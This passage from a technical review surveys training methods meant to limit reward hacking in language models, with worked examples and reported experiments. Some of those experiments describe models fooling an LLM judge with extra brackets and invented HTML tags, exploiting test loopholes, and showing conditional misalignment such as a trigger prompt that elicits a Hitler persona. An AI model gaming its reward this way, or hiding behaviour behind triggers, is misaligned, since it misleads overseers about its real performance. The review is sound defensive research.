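Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are an earlier method with the same aim. They build an object step by step and treat probability as a fluid that enters at the start and flows through the partial objects. Training balances the flows so that the amount reaching each finished object is proportional to its reward. This balancing matters when some objects can be reached by more paths than others. Sinha and colleagues give an example of a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reached by 35 paths and the other by seven. GRPO reached both early in training but ended with nearly all its samples at the endpoint with 35 paths, while IPS-GRPO continued to sample both.

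Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the idea to reasoning models. They describe their method as sampling in proportion to reward, but its target is

π0(y)·exp(b·r(y))/Z,

with b = 15 and rewards measured in standard deviations of the sampled group. This is π\* with a penalty weight of 1/15. Training minimises the square of log Z + log π(y) − b·r(y) − log π0(y), where a small network learns log Z. As Zhu and colleagues prove for their basic version, the expected gradient is equivalent to that of the KL divergence from the policy to the target. In theory, then, the flow formulation leads to the same policy as ordinary KL-regularised training.

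The version they actually train differs in a way that matters for reward errors. To keep gradients stable on long answers, it divides both log probabilities by the answer's length. The loss is then zero only if

log(π(y)/π0(y)) = length × (b·r(y) − log Z).

If one of two 100-token answers has a reward one standard deviation higher, that difference now multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1,500) instead of exp(15). This makes the target practically the same as reward maximisation, except that answers with equal rewards and lengths keep their base odds relative to each other.

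Zhu and colleagues report average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on six mathematics benchmarks, along with more varied solutions. These results support FlowRL as a way of training on checkable answers, but they don't show that matching a reward distribution caused the gains, since the method also changes the loss, how length is treated and how old samples are weighted. Sinha and colleagues found no consistent advantage for FlowRL over GRPO. In their grid experiment, training concentrated on one of the best regions although all of them had equal rewards, so the concentration must have come from the training process and not from FlowRL's target.

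### The two directions of KL divergence

Training towards a target distribution can minimise the KL divergence in either direction. Reverse KL, KL(π‖target), averages over the policy's outputs, so it has no term for target outputs that the policy never produces. Forward KL, KL(target‖π), averages over the target's outputs and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. Many researchers therefore blame reverse KL for mode collapse and recommend forward KL for variety.

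GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this reasoning applies mainly to policies too simple to match the target. If a policy can match it exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same distribution, and variety depends on the target π\*, which can be narrow. At β = 0.001, a difference in reward of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10^43. Equal rewards leave the odds unchanged, so a correct answer that starts out rarer than another stays rarer by the same ratio.

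The paper's title overstates its result. A policy that keeps the base policy's odds has not collapsed if the base policy was varied, and a larger β gives a flatter target. The formula for π\* shows how β sets the balance between reward and base probability. In the three-answer example, the exploit becomes as likely as the good answer at β = 2/log 29, or 0.59, and true reward reaches zero at the same β.

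If the penalty is forward KL, KL(π0‖π), the target becomes β·π0(y)/(Λ − U(y)), where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example, true reward peaks at 0.31, compared with 0.37 under the usual penalty, because forward KL adds only a small penalty when a rare output becomes common.

*TMPO* (2026), which trains image-generating diffusion models to match a distribution over trajectories, also recommends forward KL. It argues from Pinsker's inequality that a forward KL of δ keeps every trajectory's probability within √(δ/2) of its target. It claims that reverse KL offers no such guarantee, but Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound for reverse KL. Forward KL is stricter only about target outputs to which the policy gives almost no probability.

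### When the reward is only right or wrong

With a binary reward, as with a capped score, many policies tie for the maximum, and a KL penalty selects one of them. As β falls to zero, π\* approaches the base policy restricted to accepted outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model. It has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy of any policy that gives only accepted outputs.

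If the base policy gives accepted outputs with probability A, then π\* gives them with probability

A/(A + (1 − A)·exp(−1/β)).

To reach a 90% acceptance rate, β must be 0.23 if A is 10%, and 0.45 if A is 50%. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target rate and calculating β from it.

The filtered model cannot serve as a reverse-KL target because it gives rejected outputs zero probability. This makes the reverse KL infinite for any policy that can produce one, which includes all standard language models, though the forward KL is finite. At very small β, ordinary training also may not come close to the filtered model, because a neural network may be unable to represent it. A network can easily repeat one accepted text, but matching the filtered model's relative probabilities across all accepted texts requires coordinating the choice of every token.

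Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which a checker accepts if the first and last symbols match. The policy sees only the previous symbol when choosing the next, so it can't remember the first one. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The best forward-KL policy of the same kind stays much more varied, but its outputs pass the check only 39% of the time, barely above the base policy's 35%. So forward KL avoids collapse here by giving up most of the improvement. When the policy can remember both earlier symbols, it can represent the filtered model, yet gradient ascent at small β still collapses. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse, which again suggests that the path of training causes it, not the optimum.

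Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train towards the filtered model using α-divergences, which range from forward to reverse KL. This lets them choose how much accuracy to give up for variety. On theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, their method covered more problems than any of the earlier methods they compared it with.

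### Losing whole strategies

Variety may also be necessary for accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on problems with checkable answers and saw test accuracy improve, then drop abruptly. The drop occurred with GRPO and two variants, and adding a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetric relative of KL) did not prevent it. They attribute it to a loss of reasoning strategies, which they define as groups of outputs that the same parameter updates tend to reinforce.

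One of the paper's theorems says that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. This follows from the exponential form of π\*, but it doesn't show that penalties fail in general. For example, if two equally common strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time, π\* chooses the better one only 2.7 times as often at β = 0.1. Another theorem gives a minimum number of strategies for a given accuracy. All the models tested in the paper satisfied it, but this is weak support because the bound contains an unspecified constant.

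Huang, Xu and Li also propose a warning signal that requires no labels. For each sampled output, they calculate the direction in which the model's logits would have to move to make that output more likely. The signal is the squared length of the sum of these directions, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It is about 1 when the directions are unrelated and equals the group size when they are all the same. In their runs, it passed a threshold of 1.013 before accuracy dropped. Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods during training and keeps any one of them from dominating. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi.

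### Whether variety protects against reward errors

Almost all of this evidence concerns variety under a reward the experimenters treat as correct. On the hyper-grid, the reward defines the right answer. HypoSpace and the three-symbol example use exact checks, and FlowRL, the Lean experiments and Mesh Learning use checkable problems. The molecule scores only approximate how a real drug would behave, but Sinha and colleagues counted successes with the same scores they trained on. None of these tests used a deliberately misspecified reward and compared it with a separate true one.

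The three-answer example suggests that variety alone gives little protection. The table compares several targets.

| Target | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | E[V] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to U | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Proportional to U + 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | −0.29 |
| Equal shares for answers with U of at least 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Base probability × U | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
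| Base policy restricted to U of at least 1 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| FlowRL's target, without its length correction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Inverse probability scaling gives the policy in the first row. It removes the factor that had held the rare exploit back, so at the start of training the exploit's logit rises at a rate of 2.96 while the good answer's falls. Comparisons also determine U only up to an added constant, but adding 1 to every score changes a reward-proportional target, as the second row shows. So "in proportion to reward" has no definite meaning for a learned reward model until someone chooses a zero point.

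The third row shows the small-β limit of a method that GX-Chen and colleagues call mode-anchored reward augmentation. The method adjusts the rewards of all outputs above a threshold so that they become equally likely, however rare they were under the base policy. In this example, the good answer and the exploit therefore have the same probability at every β, and true reward is always zero. A cap at the same threshold gives a true reward of 0.93 because it keeps the base policy's 29-to-1 odds against the exploit.

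So the protection in the better rows comes from the base policy, not from variety. Multiplying base probability by U gives the same policy as the χ² penalty at λ = 0.16. If the exploit were as good as its score, with V = 3, the order would change. Sampling in proportion to U would then earn 2.50, and the base-weighted version would earn 1.19.

Collapse can even remove an error. Suppose a checker accepts both the good answer and the exploit. The filtered model gives the exploit 3.3% of the time, but plain gradient ascent drives its share towards zero because the good answer starts out more common and its lead grows. If the exploit had started out more common, gradient ascent would have driven the good answer's share towards zero instead. The filtered model avoids this risk because no accepted output becomes more than 1/A times as likely as before.

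An older proposal was meant to protect directly against misspecified rewards. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* changes the advantage so that an action stops gaining probability once the model has learned to predict its reward. In a simple setting, this adds each reward to the initial logits once, which gives π\* at β = 1 without a penalty. The protection is limited in the post's own example, where an agent can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or tamper with its reward signal for 100, and starts out tampering 99% of the time. By the post's calculation, it ends up tampering 99.98% of the time, and a softmax over those rewards would give pizza an even lower probability. In a small experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, policies stayed mixed, but results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards random choice.

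One practical advantage of variety is that good answers remain available when the reward is wrong. If a policy gives the exploit 75% of the time and the good answer 25% of the time, 68% of sets of four samples will include at least one good answer, which a better judge could then pick out. A policy that has collapsed onto the exploit gives the judge no good answer to pick.

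## Changing the gradient step

Training usually stops well before it reaches the best policy for its objective, so the result also depends on the path the parameters take. Researchers have tried to keep the parameters away from reward errors by changing the update while leaving the reward as it is. They limit the update's size, penalise large gradients, restrict the update's direction or change the prompt it applies to.

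### Small steps and long distances

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older relative of PPO, caps the average KL divergence between the policy that generated the current batch and the updated policy at a small number δ. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the set of parameters within this limit a trust region. PPO's clip is also meant to limit each update. It applies however large a token's advantage is, so it limits how much a very large reward error can change the policy in one batch.

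PPO doesn't strictly enforce this limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that once a token's probability ratio is past the limit, updates for similar samples and the optimiser's momentum can still push it further. Clipping usually stops the ratio from going far past the limit, but doesn't guarantee it. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites a proof that clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update.

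Even a strict limit on each step would not limit the total distance the policy moves. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20% per batch, it can go from one in a million to one half in 72 batches.

The same thing happens with whole outputs, as the formula for π\* shows. Suppose each step maximises E[U] minus κ times the KL divergence from the current policy, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy. The steps then add up like the repeated rounds in the goblin case, and k steps give π\* with β = κ/k. With κ = 100 in the three-answer example, a single step changes the odds between the exploit and the good answer by 2%. The exploit's probability reaches 12% after 100 steps, 59% after 200 and 99% after 400. The KL divergences of the 400 steps sum to only 0.013 nats, but the final policy is 4.5 nats from the base policy.

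Many RLHF set-ups therefore combine a clip for each step with a KL penalty for the total distance. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, object that the policy must then stay close to both the current policy and the base policy, and that fewer and fewer policies meet both conditions as training goes on. They merge the two limits into one objective,

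E[U] − κ·[α·KL(π‖π0) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖πt)],

where πt is the current policy and α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two. The best next policy is proportional to π0^α · πt^(1−α) · exp(U/κ).

If the current policy is π\* with optimisation pressure t = 1/β, this step produces π\* with pressure (1 − α)t + 1/κ. For any positive α, repeating the step makes the pressure level off at 1/(ακ), so the policy converges to the ordinary KL-regularised policy with β = ακ. With κ = 100 and α = 0.01, the exploit has a probability of 11% after 400 steps and never exceeds 12%. With α = 0, the pressure grows by 1/κ at each step without limit, so the exploit's probability keeps rising.

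He and colleagues saw a similar difference in training. Their algorithm samples outputs from the current policy and trains on them with weights based on the formula above. Lowering α improved the results but made answers longer. At α = 0 the answers became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end-of-text marker. Their other test settings included κ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, which in the limit would give a very weak penalty of β = 0.005 for rewards in standard deviations. The algorithm also caps the training weights, and a cap of 20 worked best. At κ = 0.05, an output only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches this cap at the start of training, so larger errors add no further weight in a single step.

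Averaged over three tasks, the new algorithm's answers beat the base policy's in 92.4% of comparisons, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference comes from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and on harmlessness the two were almost equal. He and colleagues also report more reward for a given amount of KL, but they measured KL in a way that favours their method. They used the distance from the base policy for GRPO and the other baselines, but for their own algorithm they used the α-weighted mixture, which mostly counts the much smaller distance from the current policy.

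### Penalising steep slopes

A limit on distance, whether per step or in total, ignores whether the reward is accurate where the policy is heading. Ackermann and colleagues try to keep training in regions where it is. They suspect that reward hacking often ends at sharp optima, where a small change to the parameters would lose much of the proxy reward. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

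J(θ) − γ·‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second term is the squared length of the gradient.

For a single parameter at distance x from a peak with curvature c, the slope is about cx and the penalty is γc²x². At the same distance, the penalty is therefore a hundred times as large for a peak ten times as sharp. The slope and the penalty are both zero exactly at the peak, however sharp it is. The penalty still matters because training approaches the peak from outside, and sampling noise keeps moving the parameters around it.

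Following this penalty exactly would require second derivatives for all of the model's parameters. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the necessary term from two ordinary gradients:

1. Sample outputs and compute g1, the gradient of the training loss, which falls as proxy reward rises.
2. Shift the parameters by a small multiple ε of g1, which makes the loss slightly worse.
3. Compute a second gradient, g2, at the shifted parameters with the same outputs.
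4. Restore the parameters and update them with g1 + γ(g2 − g1)/ε.

The difference between the gradients measures how quickly the slope is changing. If γ equals ε, as in the mathematics experiments, the formula reduces to g2, so training uses the slope at the shifted point. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method for finding flat optima, does much the same. The extra computation adds little to training time, most of which is spent generating text. In one set-up, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60.

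### From flat optima to accurate rewards

The theory behind the method assumes that outputs are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a normal distribution. Changing the parameters moves the mean of that distribution. At a flat maximum, small shifts in the mean barely change the expected score, so if the score is a smooth function of the output, similar outputs rarely get very different scores.

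The next step assumes that true reward changes gradually too, so that two outputs within a distance δ differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy puts more than K points between such a pair, and K is larger than Lδ, then the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Let P be the share of such pairs among the policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's average Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

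2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P.

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Flatter optima have a smaller P, which reduces this source of error. But the formula gives only a lower limit on the error, so the reward can still be inaccurate when P is zero.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if the proxy has a maximum that is flat but wrong, the penalty could steer training towards it. A low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this in their experiments, but sycophancy seems a plausible case, because a reward model that adds a point for every flattering answer, whatever its wording, has no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues also note that texts are discrete, that the distance between them is hard to define, and that true reward in mathematics may not be smooth, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

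A small example shows what the penalty can and can't do. It leaves out the ordinary answer and gives the good answer and the exploit one logit each. If p is the exploit's probability, the expected proxy reward is 1 + 2p and the penalty is 8γp²(1 − p)², which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2. When γ exceeds about 1.3, a policy that starts with almost no exploits stops before p reaches 1/2. When γ is smaller, the policy ends up always giving the exploit. At γ = 2, it stops at p = 8%, with a true reward of 0.84, but the penalty would hold it there even if the exploit deserved its score.

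### Resetting the reference policy

Before testing the explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues examined reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference policy and which *Scaling Up RL* had used in long runs. They trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold standard, scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

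| Model | GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, repeated rounds at one β should lead to the same policy as a single round at a smaller β, so the experimenters compared resets at β = 0.3 with a single run at β = 0.06. When the two should have matched, their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Lowering β in stages without moving the reference helped less than resets. The training procedure therefore affected gold reward in a way that the formula for π\* cannot explain.

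Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter optima. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell once the reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs and a direct measure of sharpness fell with it. This pattern fits their theory, but all three might fall just because training is converging. They also suggest that moving the reference keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round.

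### Gradient regularisation against the KL penalty

Experiments tested the explicit penalty, without a KL penalty, on three kinds of reward. For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference data and later judged the answers against reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward came either from rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct solution. The table gives win rates for instructions and true accuracy for math.

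| Reward and size of policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
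| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Reward hacking was clearest with the judge. Without a penalty, policies learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation left the policy more accurate.

The rule-based reward had a different weakness. It gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting, and training without gradient regularisation focused too much on formatting. With gradient regularisation, models followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy was 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. After step 250, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation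 and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. These changes are small, and improving on easy questions at the expense of hard ones doesn't exploit an error in the reward.

The comparison with KL is fairer for the instruction task, where the experimenters tuned the strength of both penalties. In mathematics they fixed the KL weight at 0.05 and gave gradient regularisation a higher learning rate, so a better-tuned KL penalty might have closed some of the gap. When they repeated the whole instruction experiment for three 1.5-billion-parameter models, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, though resets did best with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1 Nano was both labeller and judge, so errors it makes in both roles would not show up in these win rates.

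The best evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from summarisation with the gold reward model. With strong gradient regularisation, the proxy's loss on the policy's outputs fell below its starting value, so the policy had moved to outputs that the proxy ranked more accurately than the base policy's. Neither the KL penalty nor resets achieved this.

### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Gradient regularisation performed much worse in a later test, reported in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward on problems without the loophole. They describe the study as preliminary.

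They first compared a clean run with one in which the model learned to use the loophole. In each run they measured the main direction in which the parameters had moved since the start. In the clean run, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the hacking run the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

Their method, trusted-direction projection, holds training to directions learned from clean data. It starts with a small number of supervised steps on clean examples and records the change in each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks this change into separate directions, ordered by size, and the method keeps the K largest. Let the columns of a matrix S be these directions on the output side of the weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, the gradient G becomes

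S·Λ·Sᵀ·G.

Multiplying by Sᵀ and S removes every part of the gradient outside the trusted directions. The diagonal matrix Λ weights each direction by its share of the clean change.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
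| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model learned the loophole within about 50 steps. With K = 5 or 10, it did not exploit the loophole during the first 200 steps, and with K = 1, its proxy reward had not reached the hacking level after 400 steps. Deng and colleagues claim only to delay exploitation, which is appropriate because the method does not rule out a trusted direction that also helps the model exploit the loophole.

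Some of the delay may come from slower learning. The projection discards most of the gradient, and the weights in Λ sum to one, so they shrink what remains when K is above 1. The study doesn't include a comparison with ordinary training at a lower learning rate. Slower learning can't be the whole explanation, since the projected runs reached true rewards at least as high as the ordinary run's peak. The method also needs clean examples of the task, so it requires more information about correct behaviour than a KL penalty does.

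Gradient regularisation may have failed here because the optimum was flat but wrong, a possibility Ackermann and colleagues warned about. A loophole that works reliably for many differently worded answers would not form a sharp peak. The penalty may also have been too weak; Deng and colleagues don't report its strength.

### Changing the prompt behind an update

The methods so far try to keep a policy from learning an error. Inoculation prompting instead lets the policy learn the error but tries to confine it to prompts that ask for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. For example, if the training data contain code that passes only the visible test, the prompt asks for code that works only on that test. Developers leave the request out when they use the model.

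One likely reason this works is that the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, which leaves less for training to change. In supervised training, the push on an output's logit equals 1 minus the output's current probability. If the exploit has a probability of 1% under the plain prompt and 90% under the inoculation prompt, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

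The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained entirely on code that cheated its tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct solutions after this training than before. The method also reduced sycophancy in a small Gemma model, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Protection seemed to weaken with longer training, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave on request. Developers also have to know the unwanted behaviour in advance to describe it in the prompt.

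In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training outputs, so developers can sample an output under one prompt and update on it under another. This leaves the output's reward unchanged but raises its probability under the second prompt. Wichers and colleagues describe a version that samples under the ordinary prompt and updates under the one that requests the behaviour. In concurrent work that they cite, Azarbal and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning by varying the prompts, under the name recontextualisation.

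*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when an added instruction hinted at it, and almost never in use, when the instruction was removed. Developers also want a model to solve the problems, however, and one that cheats on nearly all of them in training gets little practice.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. Such a prompt might tell the model that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic study found inoculation substantially reduced this spread.

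Dubiński and colleagues then showed that the spread can persist but appear only under certain prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that can make it claim to be Hitler, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model almost never made the claim when there was no system prompt, compared with a rate of 31% without inoculation. But given the inoculation prompt, those nine models made the claim nearly every time. Some also made it when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Another inoculation prompt led to far fewer such triggers, so the size of the problem depends on the wording.

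These experiments used supervised training on outputs that the model had not written, whereas Anthropic's models presumably learned from their own outputs and reasoning. To match that more closely, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when trained on its own outputs and 21.6% when trained on another model's. Under similar or opposite prompts, the model trained on its own outputs gave no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

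*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explores a related approach, which labels training prompts according to how the outputs will be evaluated so that the model can learn how its behaviour should change under better evaluation. The approach does not try to keep the flawed reward from affecting ordinary behaviour. The paper tests it only in two small proof-of-concept experiments.

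## Optimising for the worst plausible reward

The methods so far train on a single proxy reward, U, although many different rewards would fit the same comparisons. Robust optimisation keeps a whole set of plausible rewards and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

maximise over π: the minimum of E_π[R] over all rewards R in the set.

A policy is scored by the lowest value it earns under any reward in a set of plausible rewards, as if an adversary saw the policy and then picked the reward. If the true reward V is in the set, the policy earns at least this minimum under V. A set that is too small may leave V out, and then the guarantee fails. But if the set is too large, every departure from the base policy looks harmful under some reward in it.

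### Several reward models instead of one

The simplest set is a handful of trained reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the average. The second takes the minimum for each output. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

average of the scores − λ·(variance of the scores).

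Suppose a second reward model matches U on the ordinary and good answers but scores the exploit 0 instead of 3. The minimum is then 0 for the exploit and 1 for the good answer, which removes the incentive to produce the exploit. At β = 0.25, optimising the minimum gives a true reward of 0.96 instead of −0.98. Averaging the two models lowers the exploit's score only to 1.5, which is still the highest. Adding a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.375, below the good answer's 1. But if four of five models score the exploit 3 and one scores it 0, the same penalty leaves it at 1.68, above the good answer, while the minimum is still 0. If all the models score it 3, its score stays at 3 under all three rules.

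The scores also need a common zero. A second model that gave the three answers 5, 6 and 5 would predict the same preferences as one that gave them 0, 1 and 0. But the minimum would then come from the first model every time, so the exploit would again score highest.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five 44-million-parameter proxies. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, the ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. Over-optimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the average when labels were noisy.

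Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Both cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it completely also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

The five proxies started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. Such models can disagree about outputs that the data don't settle, but they are unlikely to disagree about a preference that the labellers share, such as one for flattery. Ensembles handle random label noise better than other kinds of error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concludes that reward model ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

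### A fine-tuning term from a worst-case objective

An adversary can also choose among all rewards that fit the comparisons reasonably well, without anyone training an ensemble. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that this leads to a familiar training loss. The objective is

maximise over π, minimise over R: E_π[R] − E_b[R] − β·KL(π‖π0) + η·L(R).

Here L(R) is the Bradley-Terry loss of R on the comparisons. It penalises the adversary for choosing a reward that fits them badly, and η sets the size of the penalty. The policy b is a fixed baseline. Subtracting its reward removes the arbitrary zero point of R.

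Under suitable conditions, the order of maximising and minimising doesn't matter. For a fixed R, the best policy is then the usual π\*, proportional to π0·exp(R/β), and E_π[R] − β·KL equals β·log Z. The same formula gives R = β·log(π\*/π0) + β·log Z. Substituting this into −E_b[R] cancels the β·log Z terms, and L(R) becomes the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, what remains is

minimise over π: η·(DPO loss) − β·E_b[log π(y)].

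The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's outputs. Adding it to DPO therefore amounts to optimising for the worst reward that is plausible given the comparisons.

In the three-answer example, suppose the comparisons include only the ordinary and good answers. DPO then fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but any probability below 1 for the exploit fits the data equally well. The extra term pushes the exploit's probability towards zero if the baseline consists of the answers that labellers chose, and holds it at 1% if the baseline is the base policy. The same would happen if the third answer were excellent, because the comparisons contain no information about it.

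### Every reward with a given correlation to the proxy

Many distance penalties are worst-case objectives written another way. Maximising E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0), for example, gives the same policy as preparing for every reward R that satisfies

E0[exp((U − R)/β)] ≤ 1.

Within this set, the proxy can overrate an output with base probability q by at most β·log(1/q). When β = 1, this limit is 4.6 points for the exploit and 13.8 points for an output with a base probability of one in a million.

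Liu and colleagues, who objected to Laidlaw and colleagues' reliance on one fixed proxy, start from a different set. It contains every reward that has correlation r with the proxy over the base policy's behaviour. Once standardised, each such reward is r times the standardised proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls only that second component. The policy's worst-case gain, in standard deviations, is

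r·G_U − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G_U²),

where G_U is its gain in proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound is never higher than this for the same policy. The last square root is zero when the ratio of new to old probability is a straight-line function of U. Such a policy moves away from the base policy only as the proxy directs, so the adversary has nothing else to attack.

With three answers, only two rewards have the right average, spread and correlation (0.69). One is the true reward. Under the other, the third answer, which is the exploit, is worth 4.85 and the good answer only 0.39. The best worst-case policy gives the good answer 91% of the time and the exploit 9%, and it earns 0.81 under either reward. The same policy is best for any assumed correlation up to 0.92. With an assumed correlation of 0.90, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty gives a true reward of only 0.43. At 0.95, both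 methods produce a policy that always gives the exploit.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues. They also trained the discriminator, which estimates how far the policy has moved, for many more steps. In the RLHF task, the new method had a worst-case reward of −0.10 standard deviations, compared with −1.84 for ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm. Its true reward was slightly lower than ORPO's, at 16.32 against 16.51. A reward-model ensemble reached 16.12 and the base policy 15.97.

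In the traffic task, the worst-case reward was −268 for the new method and about −19,600 for ORPO, although both policies earned more true reward than the base policy. A reward function that produces −19,600 has to give absurdly low values in situations the base policy almost never encounters, so the figure reflects how far the policy is from the base policy more than the harm it is likely to cause. The base policy scores zero, better than either trained policy. The optimum of the worst-case objective is therefore at least zero, and training did not reach it.

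The method is also sensitive to r in practice. Liu and colleagues tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a better true reward than the base policy, and in the pandemic task, only values of 0.7 and above did. They chose r by the worst-case return of the resulting policy, which can be calculated without the true reward. They suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing else is known.

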